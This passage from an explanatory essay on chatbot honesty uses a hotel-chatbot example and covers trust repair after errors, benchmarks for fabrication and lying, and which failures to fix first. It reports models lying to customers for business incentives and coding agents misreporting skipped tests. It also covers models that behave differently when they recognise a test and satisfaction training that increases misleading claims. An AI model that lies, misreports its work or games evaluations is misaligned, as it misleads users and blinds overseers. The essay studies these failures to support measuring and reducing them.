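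The content of the explanations may be the reason. The time zone explanation accounts for a single mistake that the chatbot can easily avoid next time. The explanation for the invented article describes how the chatbot always works, so Alice has reason to expect more invented articles. The experiment can't confirm this, because each error came with its own explanation. Among people who rejected an explanatory apology, 19% complained of unnecessary information, 12% of excuses or shifted blame, and 7% said the explanation made the chatbot less credible.

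Participants also described the errors differently. When the chatbot gave the wrong time, 12% attributed the error to something the user had done and 11% to information the chatbot lacked. Only 4% blamed the user for the fabrication. Participants more often said that such systems have limits (20%), that their trust would depend on how the chatbot performed in future (20%), or that they no longer trusted it (18%). They disagreed about the biased advice, which 40% called minor and 19% called serious. Some attributed it to the chatbot's programming (12%) or its training data (9%).

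The three errors made people about equally angry and equally inclined to stop using the chatbot. But the fabrication left people less confident than the factual error did that they would get a correct answer next time.

None of this shows how much trust each apology restored, because participants chose between apologies rather than rating the chatbot after each one. The chatbot also solved the problem every time, and Alice always replied that she was satisfied. Providing a real article makes up fairly well for having invented one, but telling a guest the correct deadline does little for her if she has already lost her money.

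### Why people forgave "AI" more than an "algorithm"

Attribution theory may explain why some failures damage trust more than others. In the psychologist Bernard Weiner's version, people who see something go wrong look for the cause. They mainly consider whether the person or system responsible could control that cause, which affects blame, and whether the cause is stable, meaning that it will still be there next time. A stable cause makes people expect the same failure again, so it should do more lasting damage to trust.

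*How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures* (Candrian and Scherer, 2023) tested this with computer forecasts. In the first study, 286 people predicted college students' grades over 12 rounds with the help of a forecasting system. The researchers told half that it was an AI system, which learns from data, and half that it was an algorithmic system, which follows fixed rules. Both groups saw the same forecasts, which were nearly perfect except in the sixth round, when the forecast was off by more than 20%. Two further studies used stock or cryptocurrency prices.

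| Trust after the bad forecast (0 to 100) | "AI" | "Algorithm" |
|---|---|---|
| Grades | 67.1 | 57.1 |
| Stocks, second study | 66.5 | 59.4 |
| Cryptocurrencies, second study | 67.7 | 65.5 |
| Stocks, third study | 64.7 | 60.2 |

People in the first study rated the algorithm's error as more likely to happen again than the other system's, by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale. They saw no clear difference in how much control the two systems had over the error. Those who expected the error to recur were also less satisfied with the system, as attribution theory predicts. But this link was weak, and multiplying the estimates gives a difference in satisfaction of only about 0.12 points out of 7. Participants also answered both questions at the end, so their dissatisfaction could have made them more pessimistic about future errors.

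Attribution theory also implies that people should forgive mistakes more readily when a task is hard, because they can blame the task's difficulty. The second study, with 657 people, supports this only weakly. The gap between the two labels nearly disappeared for cryptocurrencies, which are harder to predict, but that change in the gap could easily be due to chance.

In the third study, half of the 561 participants read an explanation of the bad forecast. The explanation made no immediate difference to their trust. Over the following rounds, trust in the algorithm rose by about 1.7 points a round among people who had read it and 0.9 among those who hadn't. Trust in the AI rose by about 1.2 points a round either way. An explanation may therefore help most when people would otherwise assume the fault is permanent.

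The labels came with descriptions of how the systems worked, so participants may have been responding to the claim that one system could learn, and the word "AI" alone might have less effect. People can reasonably expect a system to recover from an error if it can learn, but a hotel's chatbot may not learn in the way a guest imagines. It can use her correction for the rest of their conversation, but the next guest may still get an invented deadline unless someone fills in the missing record or changes what the chatbot does when it can't find one. In Weiner's terms, an invented deadline usually has a more stable cause than an outdated record.

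### When the chatbot corrects itself

A chatbot might do better to correct its mistake before the user discovers it. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) recruited 120 people to talk with Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and claimed to like Italian food. Drew then stated a common health myth, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, participants got a correction from Drew, from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry or from a webpage. They rated their belief in the myth before and after the correction, and rated Drew's trustworthiness and expertise at the end.

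| Source of the correction | Fall in belief (7-point scale) | Drew's trustworthiness (1 to 7) | Drew's expertise (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Webpage | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

The source of the correction made no clear difference to whether people gave up the myth. The statistical tests appear to cover only about 102 people, or 34 in each group, so the study could have missed a modest difference. But people rated Drew's credibility about 0.8 points higher on both scales when it corrected itself.

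Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction fixed the error without damaging Drew's credibility. The experiment can't establish that, because nobody rated Drew before the mistake and every group received a correction. Self-correction may have preserved Drew's credibility, raised it or limited the loss.

Another possibility is that people credit whoever delivers the correction. Participants who heard the correction from Dr. Kerry rated Dr. Kerry 5.29 for trustworthiness and 5.59 for expertise, close to the scores Drew received for correcting itself. Drew may have gained more from being the last to give sound, well-argued advice than from admitting a mistake.

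Participants' comments suggest that the admission did matter to some of them. Several took it as a sign of honesty, and one said that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong". Another participant, who had heard the same false statement from Drew but the correction from Dr. Kerry, concluded that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie to me". Apparently, a correction from another source can make a mistake look like a lie to some people.

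The friendly conversation may also have affected how well the correction worked. Among people Drew corrected, those who had told it more about themselves tended to change their belief more (a correlation of 0.38). The other two groups showed almost no correlation. But with 33 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64, so the result needs repeating before anyone designs a chatbot around it.

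Drew also had an easier task than most chatbots, because it raised the mistake without prompting and the myth had not harmed participants. If the hotel's chatbot told the guest on Wednesday that it had no record of the deadline, she could still find the real one and cancel in time. A correction on Friday, however honest it sounded, would be too late to save her money.

### Advice about health and money

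Chen, Luo and Yin (2025), in *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, measured trust both before and after a failure. They asked 512 people in China to imagine consulting an AI doctor about fish oil. When its advice contradicted what participants already knew, their average trust fell from 5.35 to 3.19 out of 7. After they read a repair message, it rose to 3.88, recovering about a third of the loss. Everyone read some kind of repair message, so part of the increase may have come from time passing or from answering the questions again.

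The AI doctor either blamed itself for retrieving inaccurate information or blamed the user for not providing enough. It then offered either sympathy or detailed advice on dosage. Half the participants saw a human-like doctor on the screen, and the rest saw an ordinary ChatGPT window.

| Average trust after the repair message | |
|---|---|
| Blamed itself / blamed the user | 3.99 / 3.77 |
| Gave sympathy / gave information | 3.98 / 3.77 |
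| Human-like doctor / ordinary window | 4.03 / 3.72 |

These differences are small, and the averages do not reflect every combination. Of the eight, the human-like doctor that blamed the user and offered sympathy was trusted most (4.38). Blaming the user reduced trust in the ordinary chat window from 3.96 to 3.49, but did not reduce trust in the human-like doctor. Chen and colleagues infer that an AI doctor does not always need to accept full responsibility. That is reasonable if the user left something out. But if the system was at fault, the message most likely to restore trust would give the patient a false explanation.

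In *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, Han and Ko (2025) followed 294 South Koreans through three rounds of hypothetical investment decisions. About two-thirds received a bad recommendation in the second round. Half of that group then read an explanation of the loss, citing causes such as falling biotech shares and global interest rates.

| Average trust (1 to 7) | First round | Third round |
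|---|---|---|
| Good advice throughout | 4.60 | 4.88 |
| Bad advice, with an explanation | 4.50 | 4.75 |
| Bad advice, without an explanation | 4.55 | 4.73 |

Han and Ko report that trust recovered significantly more between the second and third rounds among people who read the explanation. But the two groups ended with almost the same level of trust, so the group with the explanation can only have recovered more because its trust had fallen further by the second round, before anyone had read an explanation. The averages therefore give little reason to think that the explanation restored trust, and a further round of good advice seems to have been enough to do so.

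People who knew more about finance lost more trust after the bad recommendation and regained more afterwards, perhaps because they were better at judging the adviser's performance. But a fund can lose money even when the advice to buy it was sound, so investors may forgive one loss more easily than a hotel guest would forgive an invented date.

A friendly manner can also soften the effect of a failure. For *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots*, Mou, Ye and Ma (2026) had 132 students in a Shanghai laboratory invest virtual coins over seven rounds on the advice of a chatbot called Tobi. A researcher in a nearby room secretly wrote Tobi's messages from a script. Tobi addressed half the students as "friend" and the others as "master", as a servant would. The fourth and sixth investments lost money.

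After the first loss, students' trust in the friend fell by 1.5 points out of 10, compared with 2.6 points for the servant. Mou and colleagues also describe the friend as better at repairing trust, but recovery did not differ significantly between the two in either ratings or investments. Tobi's manner had a clearer effect on investments before anything went wrong. In the second round, students entrusted 82 of their 100 coins to the friend and 69 to the servant.

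The students' ratings also changed more than their reliance. Across both groups, average trust fell from 8.2 to 6.2 after the first loss, but the next investment fell only from 76 coins to 71. A hotel that measured only what guests say about its chatbot could easily overestimate how many will stop using it.

### Whether the restored trust is deserved

Some of these experiments compared systems that were equally accurate. The "AI" and the "algorithm" made identical forecasts, and Tobi gave the same investment advice whether it was presented as a friend or a servant. The AI doctor made the same mistake whether it then blamed itself or the patient. Participants were therefore responding to labels and manners, which gave them little or no information about how often the system would be right.

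An apology can have the same effect and leave the user worse off. Suppose the hotel's chatbot invents 10% of the cancellation deadlines it gives. Using the earlier figures, a guest saves $5 but loses an average of $10 each time she relies on it, so she would do better to telephone. After an apology, she might believe that the error rate has fallen to 2% and start relying on the chatbot again. The same apology and the same renewed trust could leave her gaining an average of $3 per question if the rate really has fallen to 2%, or losing an average of $5 if nothing has changed.

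Researchers have seldom checked whether an apology leads people to trust an AI system the right amount. In *AI Apology*, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024) reviewed research from 2020 to 2023 on apologies by AI systems. Most of the studies tested whether trust, satisfaction or willingness to use the system had increased. The reviewers warn that an apology can make people feel better without informing them, which may raise their expectations too far and lead them to trust the system too much. They single out only one study, by Jensen and Khan, that measured whether people's reliance matched what the system could do.

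Apologies can also make trust more accurate. Harland and colleagues cite work by Albayram and colleagues in which apologies made people less likely to follow a system when they shouldn't and reduced their frustration. An apology that says which answers are unreliable could work like the markers on doubtful phrases, making the hotel guest more careful about deadlines without lowering her trust in everything else.

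According to Harland and colleagues, a system can apologise properly on its own initiative only if it can detect the failure, recognise its own part in it, explain the cause and change its behaviour. A language model can produce an apology without doing any of these. If the hotel can't yet stop its chatbot from inventing deadlines, an accurate apology would have to say that it may happen again. That apology would probably restore less trust than a simple "I'm sorry", and the guest would have good reason to remain cautious.

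Repair messages had little effect on average in the robot studies, but Sen and Lee cite other work in which showing that a robot had improved raised trust above its original level. A hotel guest can't easily see whether a chatbot has improved. A fifth of the people Ryser and colleagues surveyed wanted chatbots to cite their sources consistently, which would help as long as users open them. Ryser and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which even invented or irrelevant references made people trust an answer more, and trust fell only when people checked the references.

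In a better test of trust repair, researchers would give the same apology to users of two chatbots, only one of which had become more accurate. They would then count how many true and false answers each group accepted. Users of the improved chatbot should come to rely on it more, while the others should stay wary of the kind of answer that had misled them.

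## Which honesty failures developers should treat first

The company that built the hotel's chatbot has a limited number of engineers. They could spend the next few months stopping it from inventing a deadline when a record is missing, or stopping it from giving hesitant guests a false date because that sells more rooms. (The outdated record is an easier problem, since the hotel can simply update it.) Four arguments bear on the choice:

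- Developers should treat lies first, because people are likely to find them most wrong.
- Developers should treat fabrication first, because it is common and lowers people's guard.
- Regulators should penalise all careless falsehoods, because nobody can verify a machine's intent.
- Developers should treat lies and fabrications separately, because they need different remedies.

### How much weight a lie deserves

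The case for treating lies first rests on how people judge them morally, which researchers have studied more closely for human speakers than for chatbots. People usually condemn human liars more than bullshitters, but they may judge a chatbot's lie and its fabrication about equally wrong if both cost the guest the same amount. However, people lost more trust in a selfish robot than in an incompetent one.

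A lie may also be wrong when it does no harm. A guest who books because of the false Friday deadline, and never needs to cancel, loses no money. But the hotel has still used her for its own ends by controlling what she believed, and she would probably object if she found out. This is a reason to give lies extra weight, but not unlimited weight. Few people would want a developer to leave hundreds of invented drug doses in a medical chatbot while its engineers removed one white lie. The developer still needs to know how many falsehoods of each kind there are and how much damage each does.

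### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, of which 200 are fabrications and two are lies. Users notice 40% of the fabrications and 10% of the lies. All of these numbers are invented. The unnoticed falsehoods are then

fabrications: 200 × 0.6 = 120

lies: 2 × 0.9 = 1.8

An unnoticed lie would have to do about 67 times (120 ÷ 1.8) as much harm as an unnoticed fabrication for the two problems to matter equally.

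The 40% is at least realistic, since it falls between the detection rates Nahar and colleagues found for subtle and blatant fabrications. The number of lies is much harder to estimate, and it greatly affects the answer. With 20 lies instead of two, the required ratio would fall from 67 to under 7.

Engineers also need to know how much of each problem they can remove. If three months of work could prevent either half of the fabrications or all of the lies, they would be choosing between 60 fewer unnoticed fabrications and 1.8 fewer unnoticed lies. A lie would then have to be about 33 times as harmful as a fabrication to justify working on lies first.

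### What the calculation leaves out

Ordinary differences in what is at stake could produce a ratio as large as 67. A chatbot with missing records may invent anything from a breakfast time to a cancellation deadline, while the sales lie appears only when someone is about to spend money. If the average unnoticed fabrication costs a guest $1 and the average unnoticed lie costs $100, the 120 fabrications cost $120 and the 1.8 lies cost $180.

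*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) warns that a system could also aim its lies at the least informed users, who are least able to detect them. Fabrications may reach these users too, but not because the chatbot selected them. A low rate of complaints about lies could therefore mean that the chatbot rarely lies, or that it lies mostly to people who won't find out.

Some lies hide other failures from the people responsible for fixing them. For example, an AI coding agent might report that its program works when it has skipped the tests. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a consultancy's reading of a system card (a developer's published report on its tests of a model), puts the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work at 65.2% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.6% for the later Claude Fable 5. Suppose one false report conceals a fault that causes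 200 more fabrications in the next 10,000 answers. That lie would add another 120 unnoticed falsehoods. It would also make the original count unreliable if the developer based that count on the agent's own reports.

The calculation ignores the damage that falsehoods can do when people notice them. A guest who discovers the error too late loses her money and perhaps her trust. In the example, users notice 80 fabrications and 0.2 lies, so a discovered lie would have to destroy 400 times as much trust as a discovered fabrication to matter equally. One guest's disappointment is unlikely to differ that much between the two. But a newspaper story about a chatbot that lies for profit would reach thousands of people who had never used it.

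Fabrication may also have a wider effect if it lowers people's guard, an idea that comes mainly from the experiments with human bullshitters. Students who didn't see the correct answers became no warier of a chatbot that was always wrong, but the same would be true if the chatbot had been lying. The frequency of fabrication is therefore a stronger reason to treat it first than its possible effect on people's guard.

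### Scoring rules that reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, traces fabrication to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns the patterns in a large body of text, but some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

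Later training could teach a model to say that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The researchers argue that models keep guessing because developers optimise them for tests that give a wrong answer the same score as a blank one.

A model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and responds "I don't know" to the other 30 scores 70%. If it guessed on those 30 instead and got six right, it would score 76%, despite making 24 false statements. Of the ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but could still rank an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer containing fabrications.

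Their remedy is to state a confidence target, *t*, in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Guessing scores above zero on average only when the chance of being right, *p*, is greater than the confidence target, *t*. Suppose the hotel's chatbot has a 40% chance of being right if it says "Friday". Under ordinary scoring, guessing earns 0.4 points on average and silence earns none. With a target of 50%, a wrong answer loses one point, so guessing loses 0.2 points on average and the chatbot scores better by admitting that it has no record. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points.

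Kalai and colleagues want the established benchmarks to adopt such targets. They argue that adding a few hallucination tests would not help much if a model that guesses still scores higher on all the others. A search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess either. The hotel's chatbot could search its database, find no cancellation terms, and still score higher by guessing.

This is a mathematical argument about incentives. It doesn't show how much fabrication would fall if developers changed the scoring. That depends on how closely they train models to do well on these tests and how well a model can estimate its own chance of being right. Changing the scoring would also do nothing about the sales lie. That chatbot has the real deadline on record, so it could earn full marks on the test by answering "Thursday" and still tell a hesitant guest "Friday".

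### Training on human approval

Pressure comes from raters' preference for confident answers as well as from benchmarks. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes this preference much as DeVilling does. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how training for user satisfaction affected two small open models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b.

The experiment simulated a marketplace in which an AI assistant helps someone shop for a product with a particular feature, such as a phone with 5G. The assistant's private information shows that the cheapest product has the feature, shows that it doesn't, or leaves the question open. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8b.

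| Assistant's information about the product | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Claiming a feature without any information about it is confident fabrication, while claiming one that the records rule out is much closer to the sales lie. Training for satisfaction greatly increased both.

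To test whether the models had become confused or merely indifferent, Liang and colleagues compared what each model claimed with what it privately represented as true. They estimated the private belief, *p*, by asking a multiple-choice question and reading the probability that the model assigned to each option. They then calculated a Bullshit Index:

index = 1 − |correlation between *p* and the model's claims|

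An honest speaker says yes when *p* is high and no when it is low, so the correlation is near 1 and the index is near 0. A consistent liar does the reverse, so the correlation is near −1, but the index is still near 0 because the liar's claims also depend on *p*. The pure bullshitter from the bus example, whose claims have nothing to do with *p*, gets an index near 1.

The index rose by about 0.29 after training. The models' private estimates remained fairly good, so the main change was that their claims followed those estimates less closely.

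Liang and colleagues also counted four types of bullshit in the marketplace conversations and estimated how much each reduced the value shoppers got from their choices. Negative numbers in the last two columns mean a worse outcome for the shopper.

| Type | Meaning | Increase after training | Effect on shopper, before | Effect on shopper, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent language with no useful content | 39.8% | 0.11 | 0.08 |
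| Weasel words | Vague phrases that avoid a firm claim | 26.8% | −0.15 | 0.04 |
| Paltering | True statements chosen to mislead | 57.8% | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | Claims stated without evidence | 55.6% | −0.58 | −0.53 |

None of the positive effects met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. Paltering became the most harmful type, about 1.7 times as harmful as an unverified claim. That ratio is far below the 67 in the invented example, and it is one of the few available measurements of relative harm. But it doesn't show how harmful lies are, because paltering uses true statements, and every conversation concerned a similar purchase, which kept the range of possible losses narrow.

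Meanwhile, evaluators gave the top satisfaction rating to more than 80% of the assistant's answers after training, a 48% increase. A developer who watched only that number would have concluded that the assistant had improved.

The increases were smaller, roughly 8% to 10%, on a broader set of 2,400 scenarios covering 100 kinds of AI assistant. The marketplace probably exaggerates the effect because the assistant always had something disappointing to hide or a gap to fill. Both models are small and old, and commercial developers now combine approval with other training signals. The experiment shows that training for satisfaction can cause this damage, but not how much of it remains in today's products.

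### Penalising careless falsehood

Liang and colleagues could read the probabilities inside open models. A regulator investigating a company's private chatbot may see only its answers, and the company can reply that a machine has no intentions. Evans and colleagues propose a standard that avoids this dispute. An AI system commits a "negligent falsehood" if it makes a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false and it should have been able to tell this. They see this as a broader version of lying that is easier to assess.

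The hotel's chatbot would break this rule if it contradicted its record to make a sale, or if it had no record and stated a date anyway, even though it should have been able to tell that it was guessing. It would not break the rule by saying that it can't confirm the date, or by repeating an outdated record that it had good reason to rely on, though the hotel might be negligent for not updating the record.

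One rule therefore covers both failures that worry the engineers. It has an advantage in law because an investigator can apply it without settling whether a sales target is an intention. It also removes an odd incentive, since a rule against lies alone would favour a company whose chatbot kept no records and so could not contradict them.

The rule needs an assessor to decide what is true and how much care is enough. Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture the assessor and use it for censorship. Even an honest assessor cannot penalise false answers that it believes, so developers would have a reason to make answers convincing to it.

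A rule about false statements would also miss paltering (misleading people with true statements), which did the most damage per conversation in the trained shopping assistant. A chatbot could avoid every negligent falsehood by refusing to answer anything, so a regulator would also have to judge usefulness.

The rule also treats the sales lie and the invented deadline alike, which makes sense for compensating a guest who lost the same money either way, but less sense for preventing future cases. The lie will recur whenever lying is rewarded, and a chatbot that lies to customers for a reward might also lie to its developers for one. Investigators could start with negligence and treat evidence that false answers are more common when they profit the company as an aggravating factor.

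### Testing honesty separately from accuracy

Intent is still hard to establish, but researchers have found ways to check one part of a lie, whether a model's statement contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard definition of a lie and takes a model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently when it isn't pressured to give another.

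Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples is about a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. A prompt first gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, perhaps while writing a press statement. The researchers then ask the model about the same fact three times in neutral terms. Another language model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares the claims. The claim made under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the neutral answers. A model whose neutral answers are wrong is inaccurate but can still be honest.

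*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure. Some prompts ask the model to invent statistics or write disinformation. Others ask it to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, or test whether it will stand by a falsehood it has just told.

In the hotel example, the test would catch a chatbot that says "Thursday" when asked neutrally but "Friday" when trying to close a sale. It would classify an answer based on the outdated record as honest but inaccurate. If the chatbot gave inconsistent dates when asked neutrally, the test would not count the invented deadline as a lie, because the chatbot would have no belief to contradict. By design, the benchmark leaves that kind of fabrication to other tests.

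In early 2025, Ren and colleagues reported lie rates for ten leading models, ranging from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Those models are now out of date, but the correlations still suggest that a company can reduce honest errors by building a more knowledgeable model without making it lie less often.

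A good score is limited evidence of honesty, because the benchmark counts an evasive answer as not lying. A model could score 100% by dodging every question. No model in the main comparison was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. The benchmark also doesn't cover lies of omission, and its automated judgments agreed with human ones 86.4% of the time on a sample of 150. Many of the prompts amount to a user or company asking for false text, which is different from a chatbot deceiving a customer because it is profitable.

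*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) examines the last gap. Its benchmark, KnownLieBench, has AI agents handle customer service disputes over matters such as refunds, security deposits and insurance claims. Before each conversation, the agent must correctly answer a neutral question about what the customer is owed. It then receives either a business incentive to deny the claim, with no mention of lying, or an explicit instruction to deny it and give a false explanation. The rates below are averages over three levels of customer trust.

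| Model | Lied when given only an incentive | Lied when instructed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.6% | 36.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 23.8% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37.5% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.1% | 86.4% |

On average, the 18 models lied about 24% of the time with an incentive alone and 69% with an instruction. A developer that buys a model for customer service can greatly change the risk of lying by choosing a different one.

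These rates also show how easily the 67 could change. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 conversations set the company's interests against the customer's. A model that lied in a quarter of them would tell 25 lies, and if users noticed 10% of those, 22.5 would go unnoticed. An unnoticed lie would then need to be only about five times as harmful as an unnoticed fabrication, or about two and a half times as harmful at DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate.

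The two lies in the original example are more plausible for the best models. GPT-5.5 told no lies in at most 192 scored conversations about money or remedies that customers were owed. If those conversations were independent, the result can't rule out a true lie rate of up to about 1.6%.

Simulated customers with high trust caught fewer lies. When the agents had only an incentive, detection among the 11 models that lied most fell from 72% with the least trusting customers to 32% with the most trusting. The researchers designed trusting customers to check less, so the drop doesn't measure how people behave, but it illustrates why counting complaints would miss lies told to the users who rely on a system most.

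Lying and fabrication also overlap in the benchmark. In one example, an agent knows that a customer is owed a refund but denies it, inventing a policy about opened packages as an excuse. Outside debt collection, false policies appeared in 82% to 96% of the lies that the researchers annotated. A developer who noticed only the false policy might classify it as an ordinary hallucination.

### Company rules and measured rates

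The largest developers all publish rules related to honesty, but they emphasize different failures. Under Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, Claude should almost never lie or actively deceive anyone. This rules out white lies and paltering, which is using true statements to create a false impression. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, roughly ranked a confident right answer as best, no answer in the middle and a confident wrong answer as worst. In 2025, Google's guidelines for its Gemini app focused on factual errors that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances.

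Anthropic's rule gives lies special importance, as the first argument recommends. OpenAI's ranking contradicts the scoring rules that treat no answer and a confident wrong answer as equally bad. Google's rule is based on harm, regardless of what caused the error. None of the three covers how a company should divide its engineers' time, and a written rule is not evidence that a model follows it.

Published tests show mixed progress. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, gives Claude Mythos Preview a MASK honesty rate of 95.4%, compared with 90.3% and 89.1% for two earlier Claude models. But in September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than the company's recent models and more often followed instructions to assert claims it knew to be false. This matters to companies like the hotel, which write the standing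 instructions for their own chatbots. Anthropic's monitoring found no long-horizon strategic deception by the model.

In 2026, the software company CodingFleet compared two independent benchmarks for fabrication. Vectara's test checks a model's summary of a document for unsupported claims. The Omniscience Index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, scores answers to factual questions, adding points for correct answers, subtracting them for wrong ones and giving zero for declining to answer. This resembles the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose with a 50% confidence target.

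| Test | What it measures | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| MASK | Honesty under pressure | Claude Mythos Preview 95.4% |
| KnownLieBench | Lies to customers, with an incentive only | GPT-5.5 0%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 37.5% |
| Anthropic's input test | Avoiding false claims about available tools or missing files | Claude Mythos Preview 84.8% |
| Vectara | Summaries with unsupported claims | GPT-5.4 Mini 5.5%, GPT-5.5 9.3%, Claude Opus 4.7 12.0% |
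| Omniscience Index | Correct answers minus wrong ones | Gemini 3.1 Pro 32.9, Claude Opus 4.7 26.2 |

The rates in the last column aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that Gemini lies more often than GPT-5.5 fabricates. KnownLieBench tests models in conflicts of interest that researchers chose because they might produce lies, while Vectara's documents involve no such conflict. A developer would need to know how often its users create each situation to convert either rate into falsehoods per 10,000 ordinary answers. These benchmarks therefore can't supply the 200 and the two in the invented example.

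Results can differ even between two fabrication tests. Claude Opus 4.7 had a higher fabrication rate on Vectara's test than either GPT model in the table, yet it came second on the Omniscience Index. A model may be good at admitting ignorance about obscure facts and still add unsupported details to a summary. CodingFleet found that settings that let a model reason for longer made fabrication two to three times as common. A missing-record test on its own database would be more useful to the hotel.

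Models may also recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 showed internal signs that awareness of a test had affected a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this made the model's behaviour look better or worse, or by how much. This affects how much confidence people should place in tests of a current product, since *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the model on November 9.

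When a model can recognise a test, measures of lying are less reliable than measures of fabrication. A model that doesn't know a birthday can't produce the right date just because it recognises the test, though it may be more willing to admit ignorance. But a model that can tell the truth and lies for a reward can stop lying until the test is over. A low measured lie rate is therefore less reassuring than an equally low fabrication rate.

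### Different remedies, shared causes

*AI Deception* argues for treating fabrication and deception separately. It recommends reducing fabrication through better training data, better model design, and methods that help a model during training or use. For deception, it recommends adversarial tests, experiments that reveal its causes, and outside governance. It also warns that efforts to suppress deception may select for forms that are harder to detect.

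The hotel chatbot's invented deadline and its sales lie need different fixes. A rule that makes the chatbot stop when it finds no record would prevent the invented deadline but not the lie. Removing the sales reward would stop the lie, but the chatbot could still invent a deadline when it finds no record. Engineers who called both problems "hallucination" might fix one and assume they had fixed the other.

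A remedy for fabrication could disguise deception. Suppose the engineers train the chatbot to say "I don't know" more often. If that answer also keeps guests from learning about an inconvenient deadline, the chatbot could learn to give it even when it has the right date. Its fabrication rate would fall, but it would be deceiving guests in a new way. MASK would probably classify the answer as evasion, so developers should separately check whether the chatbot's claims of ignorance are true.

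But lies and fabrications can have the same cause. In the shopping experiment, training for satisfaction increased the assistant's false claims both when it lacked information and when its information ruled the claim out. A better training signal could therefore reduce both failures. Developers can track lies and fabrications separately and still start by looking for rewards that encourage both.

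The evidence on treating lies directly is limited but encouraging. In KnownLieBench, fine-tuning small open models on honest conversations made them lie less under an incentive. Training that rewarded successful deception didn't clearly make the models lie more often under an incentive, but the lies they told in conversations without one were more successful. A developer who measured only how often the models lied would have missed this change.

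### Using people's judgment to set priorities

Unlike benchmarks, ordinary people's judgments show developers what users feel wronged by, including conduct that costs them no money, and help predict how a public failure will affect trust. The participants who saw a manipulative chatbot exposed lost more faith in its ethics than in its abilities, which suggests that a company facing such a scandal could not recover by advertising its accuracy.

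Complaints don't measure harm, mainly because people can't complain about falsehoods they never discover. Suppose a system gives 200 users one fabrication each, and the 40% who notice all complain. If the developer makes the fabrications more plausible and only 20% notice, complaints would fall from 80 to 40, while the number of people left with false beliefs would rise from 120 to 160. A team that set priorities by complaints would count this as an improvement.

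People also disagree about what they are judging. When Liang and colleagues asked 1,500 people in two studies to identify bullshit in AI answers, their agreement ranged from 0.03 to 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Majority opinion can still be useful, but one user's label is weak evidence of what went wrong.

Developers could make better use of these judgments by weighting harms they have measured in other ways. Researchers could describe two losses of $50, one caused by a lie and the other by a fabrication, and ask people how many losses from fabrication would be as bad as one from a lie. If the typical answer were three, the 1.8 unnoticed lies would count as 5.4 fabrications, still far below 120 if all the losses were equal. If the lies cost far more money or hid other faults, there would already be a good case for treating them first, and the extra weight would strengthen it.

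It would also help to ask people for their ratings later, as the hotel could after a guest's stay. Several members of Liang's team have proposed showing evaluators a simulated outcome before collecting their ratings, so that an answer can't earn approval just by sounding good.

For most chatbots that answer factual questions, developers should probably work more on fabrication than on lies, because fabrication is common and they know several ways to reduce it. They should treat lies first where the company profits from false answers or the system reports on its own safety. The hotel's chatbot sells rooms, so its engineers should begin by checking whether it gives the false dates mainly to hesitant guests. If it does, they should remove the sales reward before doing anything else. If not, they can start with the missing records.
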